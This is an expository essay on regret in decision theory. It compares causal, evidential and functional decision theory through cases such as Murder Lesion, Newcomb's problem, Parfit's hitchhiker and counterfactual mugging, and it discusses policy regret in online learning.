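Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, accepts that agents in Egan's cases will regret whatever they do, but he denies that this is a problem for CDT. His main example is Egan's Murder Lesion. A woman has a gun aimed at the despot Alfred and cares only about whether shooting would make life in her country better. Killing him has a utility of 10, and not shooting has a utility of 0. If she shoots and misses, he will take revenge on the country, which has a utility of −30. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands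 tremble. Eight in ten people with the lesion can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only one in ten without it can, and they always hit.

The woman's credence that she has the lesion starts at 0.2, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Egan concludes that CDT tells her to shoot, though many people think she shouldn't. But two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so once she is sure she will shoot, shooting is worth −16.7. Only about one in nineteen of those who don't shoot has it, so if she is sure she won't shoot, shooting is worth 7.9.

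Joyce argues that Egan has misapplied CDT by letting the agent act on her first calculation. He compares her to a blackjack player who takes another card without looking at one of the two she holds, although looking is free. The player's estimate of her chances may be correct given what she has seen, but she'd be silly to act on it. Joyce understands CDT as requiring an agent, before she chooses, to take account of all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause.

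The woman gets such evidence from her own calculation. When she finds that shooting looks best, she becomes more confident that she will shoot, because she regards herself as free to do what she thinks best. This makes her more confident that she has the lesion. She has taken all the evidence into account only when her credence in the lesion reaches 0.25, where the expected utility of shooting is 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0. If she keeps her conditional credences fixed, her credence that she will shoot is 9/28, or about 0.32, at that point. Both acts now have the same expected utility, so she may shoot, refrain, or toss a coin.

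This reply depends on her inclinations being evidence about the lesion. If a device in her brain produced the lesion at random at the moment of choice, with probability 0.2, her leaning towards shooting would not be evidence about it. Under CDT, she should then shoot, which Joyce thinks is correct. She would be in the same position as a good shot whose gun misfires one time in five.

Joyce doesn't trust the common intuition that shooting is wrong. People tend to favour the status quo and to avoid risk when they stand to gain, and here refraining looks like the safe option. He redescribes the case so that Alfred is on his way to murder ten people. Refraining would let the murders happen, with a utility of −10. Killing Alfred would keep things as they are, at 0, and shooting but missing would lead to −40. Each utility is 10 lower than before, so the choice is the same, but some people become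 less comfortable about refraining.

Joyce's reply is hardest to accept when the correlation is so strong that nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion and nearly everyone who refrains does not. He still counts both acts as permissible. Shooters almost always miss, but those who refrain almost always give up an excellent chance to kill Alfred. A one-boxer will find this unconvincing, since people who shoot nearly always end up with −30 and people who refrain always end up with 0. Joyce gives the two-boxer's answer, that the agent's act doesn't affect whether she has the lesion.

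### Warranted regret

Joyce considers two principles that the claim "rational people avoid foreseeable regret" could mean. Under the first, an agent must not choose an act if she knows that she will later have more evidence about its consequences and will then think another act better. This rules out both shooting and refraining. Under the second, she must not choose an act if, given what she knows about her later evidence, she should already expect another act to be better.

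Joyce illustrates the difference with a very hot pepper, the bhut jolokia. Suppose an expert tells a man who is about to eat one that he will regret it. The warning is evidence that eating the pepper would be horrible, so it lowers his present estimate of the act. He should put the pepper down, as both principles imply. The woman in Murder Lesion also knows that she will regret shooting, but this doesn't lower her present estimate of shooting below that of refraining, so the second principle allows her to shoot. Joyce rejects the first principle and thinks every causal decision theorist will accept the second.

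The reason to discount a regret that she is sure to feel is that it may not be warranted. Joyce calls regret warranted if it would still be appropriate once all the relevant facts about the world were known. If she shoots, her regret is warranted only if she has the lesion, which she thinks is 25% likely. If she refrains, it is warranted only if she doesn't have the lesion, which she thinks is 75% likely. Regret is three times as likely to be warranted if she refrains, but she would then lose only 10, whereas she would lose 30 by shooting with the lesion, so her expected loss is 7.5 either way.

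Joyce adds that counting the coming regret as a further reason against an act would count it twice. The value of shooting at equilibrium is already an average of its value if she decides to shoot and its value if she decides to refrain:

| | She decides to shoot | She decides to refrain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 9/28 | 19/28 | |
| Value of shooting | −16.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Value of refraining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

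The −16.7 is the regret she would feel after deciding to shoot. It already lowers the value of shooting in the last column, in proportion to how likely she is to make that decision. For the same reason, Joyce sees no advantage in tossing a coin weighted to make her shoot 9 times in 28. Tossing it is ratifiable, because deciding to toss it tells her nothing about the lesion, but it is worth 0, like her other options.

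A defender of ratifiability might object that the agent would take back either decision if she could. Joyce replies that if she can take it back, she hasn't really decided, and her wavering will return her to equilibrium. If she can't, she has to choose using the evidence she has before deciding.

She gets less help than Mary does from the better-informed friend in Arntzenius's argument, because she knows only that her later self will favour whichever act she didn't choose. She can't follow that advice, just as Jill couldn't prescribe "whichever drug would be better".

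### Pruss's immediate regret principle

Like Joyce, the philosopher Alexander Pruss came to doubt that such regret makes a choice irrational. Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, starts from the idea that a decision is irrational if, as soon as one learns that one has made it, it becomes rational to regret not having decided differently. This gives an argument for two-boxing, since only a one-boxer would regret her decision at once.

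But Pruss then describes a case in which every choice breaks the principle. There are two closed boxes, A and B, and an agent may take only one. A predictor has put $1,000 in the box he expected her to leave. The predictor need only do slightly better than chance, as a friend might when guessing her choice. If he is right 60% of the time, once she decides on A, she thinks A is worth $400 on average and B $600. If she decides on B, the values are reversed. Pruss is inclined to think that the principle is false, though one could instead infer that both choices are irrational.

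In his repaired version, learning that one has *rationally* made a decision never makes regret rationally required. He suggests that choosing A and choosing B are each neither rational nor irrational, so the case with two boxes is no longer a counterexample. With this change, the argument about Newcomb's problem shows only that one-boxing is not rational, and no longer that two-boxing is.

Pruss notes that "rationally" can have a weaker or a stronger meaning, and Joyce's view is compatible with the repaired principle only on the stronger one. On the weaker meaning, any permissible decision is made rationally, so Joyce's woman can rationally decide to shoot and must then regret it. On the stronger meaning, "rationally" means "because rationality required it", and the principle doesn't apply to her because she was free to shoot or not.

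### Ratifiable options that are foolish

In some decisions, the only ratifiable option is one the agent shouldn't take. Joyce discusses a case by the philosopher Anil Gupta in which an agent can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or smoke nothing. People inclined to choose cigars would be slightly better off with cigarettes, people inclined to choose cigarettes would be slightly better off with cigars, and both groups would be much worse off smoking nothing. People inclined to smoke nothing would be slightly worse off if they smoked. Only smoking nothing is ratifiable, but an agent with a strong urge to smoke should think that it would probably be terrible for her to smoke nothing. Joyce thinks she'd be crazy to choose that option just to avoid a small regret.

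In *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?*, Neuteboom (2014) treats this as a counterexample to lexical ratificationism. On that view, an agent should consider unratifiable options only if no option is ratifiable. Johnny may therefore choose between pressing and not pressing, but Gupta's agent must smoke nothing.

In *More decision theory stuff*, Pruss (2025) gives a case with exact payoffs in reply to a commenter who had suggested always choosing the best of the ratifiable options. An agent may take one of three boxes, and the amounts in them depend on which box a predictor expected her to take.

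| | He expected A | He expected B | He expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes A | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| She takes B | $140 | $90 | $0 |
| She takes C | $0 | $0 | $1 |

If she decides on A, she should expect B to hold $140, and if she decides on B, she should expect A to hold $150. Only C is ratifiable, and it will get her $1. To show that C is the wrong choice, Pruss lowers the payoffs of the other boxes. Suppose A holds $51 and B holds $50 whenever the predictor expected A or B. Now A is ratifiable and clearly better than C. But A and B have only become worse, and C hasn't changed, so if C was the right choice before, it should still be right.

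Arntzenius's theory avoids this result because an agent's final credences can be in equilibrium even if C is the only ratifiable act. If her credence is 0.6 that the predictor expected A and 0.4 that he expected B, then A and B are each worth $120 and C is worth nothing. This is a better equilibrium than being certain to take C, which is worth $1.

### Ranking options by how strongly they would be regretted

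In the same post, Pruss proposed comparing how much an agent would regret each option. Suppose she has two options, X and Y. Let d(X) be the amount by which X looks better than Y, according to CDT, once she is sure she has chosen X. If d(X) is negative, she would regret choosing X, and its size is the strength of her regret. On his proposal, she should choose the option with the higher d. Pruss later found that David Barnett had already proposed this measure, which Barnett calls an option's degree of ratifiability. Philosophers call the approach graded ratifiability.

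Pruss's own motivating case has two closed boxes, A and B. A nearly perfect predictor has put $100 in the one he expected the agent to take. She has evidence that she is 75% likely to take A, perhaps because most people like her do, and taking A costs a $10 fee. Under CDT, A is worth about $75 − $10 = $65 and B about $25, so she should pay the fee. Pruss finds this wrong, because she is almost sure to get the $100 whichever box she takes. If she chooses A, it looks better than B by about $90, but if she chooses B, it looks better than A by about $110, since switching would mean paying the fee for an empty box. (Pruss leaves out the fee and gives $100.) B has the larger margin by either figure, so she should take B.

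He also describes a case in which both options are regrettable. Box A holds $60 if the predictor expected her to take B, and $10 otherwise. Box B holds $50 if the predictor expected her to take A, and nothing otherwise. Without the extra $10 in A, the two boxes would be on a par, so Pruss thinks she should choose A because of the extra money. On Joyce's view she ends up indifferent, with a credence of 0.6 that the predictor expected A, since each box then has an expected value of $30. The measure d favours A.

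| Case | First option | d | Second option | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | −$1,000 | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Psychopath button | Press | −89 | Don't press | −10 |
| Murder Lesion | Shoot | −16.7 | Refrain | −7.9 |
| $10 fee | Box A | $90 | Box B | $110 |
| Extra $10 in A | Box A | −$40 | Box B | −$60 |

So graded ratifiability implies taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it fits the common intuitions that Johnny shouldn't press and that the woman shouldn't shoot. The measure d(X) uses the credences an agent would have after choosing X, and d(Y) uses those she would have after choosing Y. With two options, comparing d(X) and d(Y) amounts to applying CDT as if she were equally likely to choose either option. Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath would then be 0.45, and pressing would be worth −39.5. The ranking of his options doesn't change as he makes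 up his mind.

Pruss was still dissatisfied with the measure, because he thought it was gerrymandered and didn't know how to extend it to more than two options. An obvious extension compares each option with its best alternative. In the case with three boxes, this gives −$40 for A, −$60 for B and $1 for C, so the agent would again take C. Comparing each option with the average of its alternatives gives $30 for A, $15 for B and $1 for C, which favours A. But the average depends on how many other options there are, including ones nobody would want.

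Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, raises a different objection, that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always choose an option she knows to be the best. The $10 fee can illustrate this. Suppose the agent knows that she will take A and that the $100 is therefore in A. She knows that A will leave her $90 richer and B will get her nothing, but d still favours B. A defender could answer that if she had instead decided to take B, she would almost certainly have found the $100 there and saved the fee.

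Gallow (2024), in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, agrees that the theory and the platitude conflict, but he gives up the platitude. He argues that CDT and Spencer's theory are also incompatible with the platitude. Gallow also describes two ways CDT's advice can be unstable. It can permit an act until the agent becomes confident that she will perform it, as with Johnny's button, or forbid an act until she becomes confident that she will perform it, as when the woman who should pay for A decides on B instead.

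*The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) presents a related theory, which distinguishes two kinds of good news that an act can bring. The act can be a sign that the world is good in ways the agent can't control, as one-boxing is a sign that the closed box is full. It can also be a sign that the act itself would make the world better. On this theory, only the second kind counts in favour of the act. Johnny's pressing is bad news of the second kind, because it is a sign that pressing would kill him.

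Any theory whose advice stays the same while the agent makes up her mind has a further drawback. Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory of this kind satisfies the sure-thing principle, the axiom that led Savage to change his answers to the Allais problem.

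## Regretting one's policy rather than one's act

A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem does not regret her act in hindsight, but she may well regret her policy, wishing that she had been a one-boxer when the predictor studied her.

Let W(π) be the average utility of having policy π, given how other people and predictors would respond to it. Then:

policy regret of π = (highest W of any policy she could have had) − W(π)

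In Newcomb's problem, hindsight regret is assessed with the contents of the boxes held fixed, while policy regret is assessed with contents that can vary, because the predictor would have expected something else from an agent with a different policy.

| | One-boxer | Two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Average if she had chosen differently from the same boxes | $991,000 | $10,000 |
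| Hindsight regret | $1,000 | $0 |
| Average with the other policy | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Policy regret | $0 | $979,000 |

The two-boxer's policy regret is an average. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, the predictor makes mistakes at random, regardless of the agent's policy. A two-boxer would then have been $999,000 better off as a one-boxer in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case, she gets $1,001,000 but would have got nothing as a one-boxer. On average, she would have been $979,000 better off as a one-boxer.

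If the predictor tossed a coin, one-boxers would average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000. The one-boxer's policy regret would be $1,000, the same as her hindsight regret. The two measures differ only when something in the world responds to the agent's policy.

### Opponents who react

Online learning is the study of algorithms that make the same kind of choice many times and improve from the results. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that the field's standard measure of regret has the same limitation as hindsight regret, and they propose policy regret as a replacement.

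Suppose a player takes action aₜ in round t, and her utility in that round, uₜ, may depend on everything she has done so far. After T rounds, her two regrets are:

ordinary regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Each formula compares her total with that of the best single action. Her opponent still reacts to her actual moves in the first formula, but to the action she is imagining in the second. If she chooses at random, both formulas use expected values.

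The prisoner's dilemma shows how much regretting one's policy can differ from regretting one's act. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a player plays 100 rounds against an opponent who plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move.

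| | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Her total | 104 | 300 |
| Best total with the opponent's moves held fixed | 104 | 500 |
| Ordinary regret | 0 | 200 |
| Best total if the opponent responds | 300 | 300 |
| Policy regret | 196 | 0 |

The constant defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Her opponent cooperates once and then defects 99 times. If she had always cooperated against those same moves, she would have got only 3, so she has no ordinary regret. But her opponent would have responded to constant cooperation by cooperating in every round, and she would have got 300.

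According to Arora, Dekel and Tewari, ordinary regret compares the player with someone who secretly makes different moves while the opponent keeps reacting to the original ones. They call this "not a feasible situation". With this comparison, an algorithm can also have low ordinary regret because it provokes the opponent until every action is equally bad, as the constant defector nearly does.

Policy regret depends on which alternative policies are considered. The table includes only players who do the same thing in every round. Someone who cooperated for 99 rounds and defected in the last would get 302, so if that policy is among the alternatives, the constant cooperator has a policy regret of 2.

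Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) that a player cannot keep both her ordinary regret and her policy regret low against some opponents, such as one who plays tit for tat. Each time she cooperates, she gets at least 1 less than she would have got by defecting in that round. She must therefore defect almost always to keep her ordinary regret low, and she then averages little more than 1 a round instead of 3. The conflict disappears if both players use suitable "stable" learning algorithms, whose choices would hardly differ if the other player's last few moves had been different. Tit for tat is very unstable, because changing one of her moves reverses the opponent's next one.

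No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Suppose a learner picks red or blue in each round, and picks red first with probability 0.5. Her opponent takes one unit of utility from her in every later round if her first pick was red, and nothing if it was blue. Over 100 rounds she loses 49.5 units on average, while someone who always picked blue would lose nothing. She had no way of knowing that red was a bad start, so her policy regret is no more a sign of poor judgement than Jill's hindsight regret over drug A. The two-boxer does not have this excuse, because she knows how the predictor works before she chooses.

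A learner can do better if her opponent has a short memory. In Arora, Dekel and Tewari's method, she repeats each action for a block of rounds and judges it by its average payoff over the block. With blocks of ten rounds against tit for tat, a block of cooperation averages at least 2.7 and a block of defection at most 1.4, so she can see that cooperation does better. They prove that if an algorithm's ordinary regret per round shrinks towards zero, applying this method can make its policy regret per round shrink towards zero too, though more slowly.

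Causal decision theorists can accept all of this. The player's moves cause her opponent's later moves, so an agent who follows CDT and knows that she faces tit for tat will cooperate until the last round. They object only when the agent's moves do not cause the response. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a single-round prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, who reasons exactly as the agent does but sits in a separate room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An agent who follows CDT defects, since her choice has no effect on her twin and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin defects for the same reason, and her policy regret is $999,000.

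### Rachel and Irene

James Joyce discusses the two-boxer's wish in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) quotes Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which a rich psychologist stops people on their way to the bank on Monday and offers them $1,000. The previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in the account of anyone he expected to refuse. Rachel, a causal decision theorist, accepts the $1,000. Irene refuses it and finds a million dollars in her account.

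| | Rachel's account is empty | Irene's account holds the million |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Accept the $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type to refuse the $1,000. It would be odd for Rachel to say no, since being that type would have made her rich. Joyce thinks Rachel can and should say yes, and that this doesn't commit her to thinking she should have refused. She is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Rachel would like to choose from the right-hand column of the table, but even then she would accept the $1,000.

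Yudkowsky quotes this passage in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) and replies that a rational person never envies someone else's mere choice. He allows that she can envy someone's genes if a predictor rewards people who have them, or someone's peculiar way of reasoning if the predictor rewards only that. But Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky's advice is "Just do the act you envy," because Rachel envies Irene only for her choice, which Rachel could have made herself.

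Regretting one's policy is a more general kind of regret, in which one wishes that some other choice had been the rational one. Yudkowsky asks whether a two-boxer would spend an extra hour thinking if she were confident that it would convince her to take one box. People normally think about a decision to find out which option is best. Yudkowsky thinks her standard of rationality is at fault if she would welcome an argument for one particular option, whether or not she now believes that argument.

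Rachel can reply that she would have welcomed such an argument before Friday, when being convinced would have affected what the psychologist expected, but that by Monday being convinced can only cost her $1,000.

### The disputed premise

Joyce and Yudkowsky agree that Rachel would be richer if she were the refusing type, and that nothing she does on Monday can cause a deposit on Friday. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the premise that Irene has better options only because of how she chooses. Joyce rejects this premise. He thinks Irene has better options because of what the psychologist believed about her on Friday, so those options are part of the circumstances in which she chooses, much like an inheritance.

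In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells supports Joyce with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the closed box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and takes one box every month, while Green has green eyes and takes both. Blue becomes far richer, though he gives up $1,000 every month for nothing. Green can reasonably wish for blue eyes without wishing to take one box. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans the agent's brain for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. The agent has no more control over this property than over eye colour, so Wells concludes that one-boxers are rich because of the opportunities they get.

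A one-boxer can answer that eye colour has nothing to do with choosing. Green knows what colour his eyes are, and they would have been green whatever policy he had. The scan is useful to the predictor only because it reveals how the agent will choose. Wells is right that she can't alter the scan once the predictor has made it, but the one-boxer can agree and still say that a different way of choosing would have produced a different scan.

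Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2019) presents the dispute as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. In his version, the open box holds $10,000 and the predictor is right 90% of the time. The two imagine playing repeatedly. Erica compares what each of them would average in her own long run: $900,000 for Erica and $110,000 for Chloe. Chloe thinks it fairer to compare both choices in the same long run. In Chloe's long run, one-boxing would have averaged only $100,000, and in Erica's, two-boxing would have averaged $910,000. Erica is in effect measuring policy regret, and Chloe is measuring hindsight regret.

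Erica claims that she creates her own opportunities by deciding to take one box. Chloe replies that if choices in one round don't affect predictions in later rounds, the predictor could make all of his predictions before the first round. Each player's long run would then be settled before she starts, and her choices would only be evidence about which long run she has. Erica concedes that she doesn't literally create her opportunities, but still thinks she should want evidence that she is in the better long run.

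Greene traces the disagreement to what each side would vary in an experiment. If the experiment varied the act and held the prediction fixed, everyone who accepted the $1,000 would end up $1,000 richer than if they had refused. If it instead varied the decision theory people use, and the psychologist then predicted their choices, those whose theory recommends refusing would usually get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so someone who cares only about causation could accept both results. Greene favours varying the decision theory.

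Rachel can therefore agree with every figure in the comparison and still defend her choice. Her policy regret measures how much it cost her to be, on Friday, the type of person who would take the money. It counts against taking the money on Monday only if she should choose according to the policy she would have liked to have.

### Binding oneself before the prediction

If Rachel could change her type before Friday, she would. Suppose that on Thursday someone offers her a binding contract to refuse the $1,000, and that the psychologist is right 99% of the time whether or not she signs. If she signs, she expects $990,000. If she doesn't, she knows she will accept the $1,000 on Monday, so she expects $11,000. Under CDT she should pay up to $979,000 for the contract, which equals her policy regret as a two-boxer.

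By Saturday the psychologist has made his prediction, and the same contract has become a bad deal. It can't affect what is in her account, and it would stop her from taking the $1,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $1,000 to avoid being bound by it. CDT gives different advice on the two days because signing causes a deposit only on Thursday.

Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem. A causal decision theorist would eagerly commit to taking one box before the prediction, but she would never commit to not smoking, even before the cancer develops. Committing to one box makes the million more likely, whereas committing not to smoke doesn't affect the lesion. They conclude that the two cases must differ in a way that matters to choice, although CDT and EDT each treat them alike.

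They also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. This saves the cost of a contract and works even when nobody offers one in time. The causal decision theorist replies that the contract and the later act have different effects. Signing on Thursday brings in the million, while refusing $1,000 on Monday without a contract brings in nothing.

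She therefore ends up recommending that people abandon CDT for future predictions and follow it for past ones. Yudkowsky, writing about AI that can modify itself, observed that a two-boxing AI would rewrite itself to take one box if it expected to face the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory should endorse its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce in a 2015 conversation, accept that CDT is inconsistent over time and regard this as rational.

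### Parfit's hitchhiker

Someone who follows EDT has no policy regret in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, since she takes one box. But she can have it in other cases, such as one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying. Being left in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

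If the agent reaches the city, paying has no further benefit, so under CDT she keeps her money. Under EDT she keeps it too, because she already knows she is safe and learning that she had paid would only be the bad news that she was $1,000 poorer. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the evidential decision theorist chooses without knowing what is in the closed box, so one-boxing can be evidence that it contains a million dollars.

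An agent who can work all this out in the desert knows that she won't pay. If she promises to pay she is lying, and the driver will probably notice. Assume the driver is equally accurate about honest promises. The average results of the two policies are:

- pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- don't pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

So not paying has a policy regret of $979,010. But an agent who pays once she is in the city has a hindsight regret of $1,000, since she would have been just as safe if she had kept the money. While still in the desert, agents who follow CDT or EDT would be glad to bind themselves to pay later.

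The difficulty arises only for an agent who doesn't mind breaking a promise. If cheating the driver would lower her utility by more than $1,000, both CDT and EDT recommend paying, and she can honestly say that she will. This may explain why so many people think it rational to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the case has moral overtones and compare it with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. This problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's but involves no promise and nobody to betray, and most people think that the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that these intuitions are too sensitive to wording to be given much weight. A causal decision theorist could instead infer that people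 who want to pay the driver are thinking about gratitude or honesty.

### How functional decision theory avoids policy regret

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent acts as she would have bound herself to act, so she doesn't need a contract. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a third way to calculate expected utility. Under all three theories, an agent imagines a scenario for each option, calculates the expected utility in that scenario, and picks the option with the highest. The theories differ in how she constructs the scenarios.

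Let U be the utility of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, P her credences, and G a graph of what depends on what. The value of an option a is:

- EDT: the expected value of U, given x and that her act is a
- CDT: the expected value of U, given x and do(act = a)
- FDT: the expected value of U, given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)

The "do" operation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply do(act = a), the agent sets her act to a in her model of the world, recalculates everything that depends on it according to the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. The graph shows only causal dependence in CDT, but also logical and mathematical dependence in FDT. An agent using FDT sets the output of her decision procedure instead of her act, and FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of that procedure with inputs P, G and x.

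Yudkowsky and Soares call the additional relation subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the world each add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, because painting one green would give no information about the colour of the other. A predictor who has an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator, while a lesion that causes cancer is only correlated with what she does.

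In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction both depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so an agent who follows FDT takes one box, which is the policy with the higher average payoff. She is then 99% sure that the closed box is full. A causal decision theorist with the same belief would value taking both boxes at $991,000 and wish she could change her mind. The FDT agent doesn't, because when she reconsiders taking both boxes, she again imagines her procedure giving that answer and the predictor expecting it, so taking both is still worth only $11,000 to her.

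The hitchhiker's case shows the other difference between FDT and CDT. When she reaches the city, a CDT agent discards every scenario in which she is still in the desert. An FDT agent uses her observation only to identify which output she is choosing, namely what her procedure does when its input is "I am in the city". The driver's judgement in the desert depended on that output, so paying is worth −$10,990 and not paying is worth −$990,000. She therefore pays, although she can see that she is safe.

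FDT also removes the instability in Death in Damascus. Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000, travelling to Aleppo costs $1,000, and Death's predictions are perfect. Under FDT, the man expects to meet Death wherever he goes, so he stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. On Joyce's version of CDT, he deliberates until his credence that he will stay is 0.5005, then acts as if he had about an even chance of surviving. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that he would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death couldn't predict, because he thinks it wouldn't improve his odds. The coin would actually raise his chance of survival from zero to 50%.

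### Regret and the choice of counterfactual

An agent who takes one box under FDT still forgoes $1,000, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this is a reason for regret. To count the $1,000 as a loss, she has to imagine taking both boxes while an accurate prediction of her procedure stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. In their view, each theory defines what would have happened otherwise in its own way, and so has its own standard of regret. An agent who follows CDT or FDT has no regrets by the standard of the theory she follows.

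This reply works equally well for one-boxers accused of hindsight regret and two-boxers accused of policy regret. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore base their argument on how much utility agents achieve in practice.

FDT also requires something CDT does not, a graph showing how everything else would differ if the agent's decision procedure gave another output. But a procedure that gives a certain output for a certain input does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336, so the agent has to reason about what would follow from something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Pearl explained how to discover causal dependence through observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem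 for the theory.

They consider avoiding the problem by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision procedure. This doesn't help, because the predictor has studied the procedure she actually uses, so she would still have to imagine him predicting as if that procedure behaved differently. They are still hopeful, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, and ordinary people can often tell when someone is predicting them.

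The missing account matters whenever it is unclear how a predictor works. Suppose two predictors are each right 99% of the time. One simulates the agent's reasoning in detail, and the other checks for a gene that is common among one-boxers but plays no part in how they decide. Under FDT, the agent should take one box with the first predictor but both with the second, since her decision procedure's output makes no difference to her genes. Wells's brain scan is harder to classify. If the neural property is a physical trace of the agent's decision procedure, the prediction depends on the procedure's output, and she should take one box. If it is an earlier cause that merely inclines her towards one-boxing, it resembles the gene, and she should take both.

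The same uncertainty affects how policy regret is measured. The figure of $979,000 assumes that the predictor would have responded to a different policy. If he bases his prediction on the gene, the two-boxer's boxes would have had the same contents whatever her policy, so her policy regret is zero. The one-boxer's policy regret is then $1,000, even though one-boxers still leave with far more money on average.

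## When avoiding one kind of regret brings the other

A traveller who pays the driver in Parfit's case gives up $1,000 she could have kept, but she is alive, and most people who would not have paid are still in the desert. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a choice in which the best policy has brought the agent nothing by the time she has to pay.

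Omega, a predictor who never lies, tells a woman that he has just tossed a fair coin and it landed tails. He asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if she was someone who would pay him the $100 on tails. She had not heard of the arrangement before the toss, so she could not have committed to paying in advance. She will never see Omega again, and nothing else depends on her answer. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so no version of her in a parallel quantum world got the money.

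Before the toss, the two policies had these expected values:

- pay: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950
- refuse: $0

In the table, each regret is the shortfall compared with the other policy, given what she knows about the coin at that point.

| | Someone who pays | Someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain before the toss | $4,950 | $0 |
| Regret before the toss | $0 | $4,950 |
| Gain if the coin lands heads | $10,000 | $0 |
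| Regret after heads | $0 | $10,000 |
| Gain if the coin lands tails | −$100 | $0 |
| Regret after tails | $100 | $0 |

Before the toss, someone who would pay should expect an average later regret of $50, and someone who would refuse should expect $5,000. The difference is again $4,950, so at that stage both ways of counting regret favour paying. The two ways conflict only because Omega asks for the money after the coin has landed.

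According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse. They refuse for the same reasons that they don't pay the driver once they are safely in the city. Under updateless decision theory, the woman pays because paying was the better policy before the toss. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes her decision as affecting both the world where the coin landed heads and the world where it landed tails. She gives the two worlds equal weight, even after she learns from Omega's arrival which one she is in.

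A commenter on Nesov's post argues for paying. She imagines that Omega instead tells her he would have given her $10,000, but he predicted that she would refuse to pay on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays, and she says that if she wants to be that sort of person, she had better pay when the time comes. Another reader objects that the coin has already landed and she is on the losing side, so she no longer has an even chance of anything.

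A third reader compares the case with a prize draw. Only two tickets remain, each costs $100, and one wins $10,000. The organisers call at a man's house while he is out, and his neighbour Bob buys a ticket for him, which loses. Bob wants his $100 back. Two readers think the man should pay, but others point out that he also has a friendship to protect and may want Bob to do the same again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize from someone who wouldn't have repaid him for a losing ticket.

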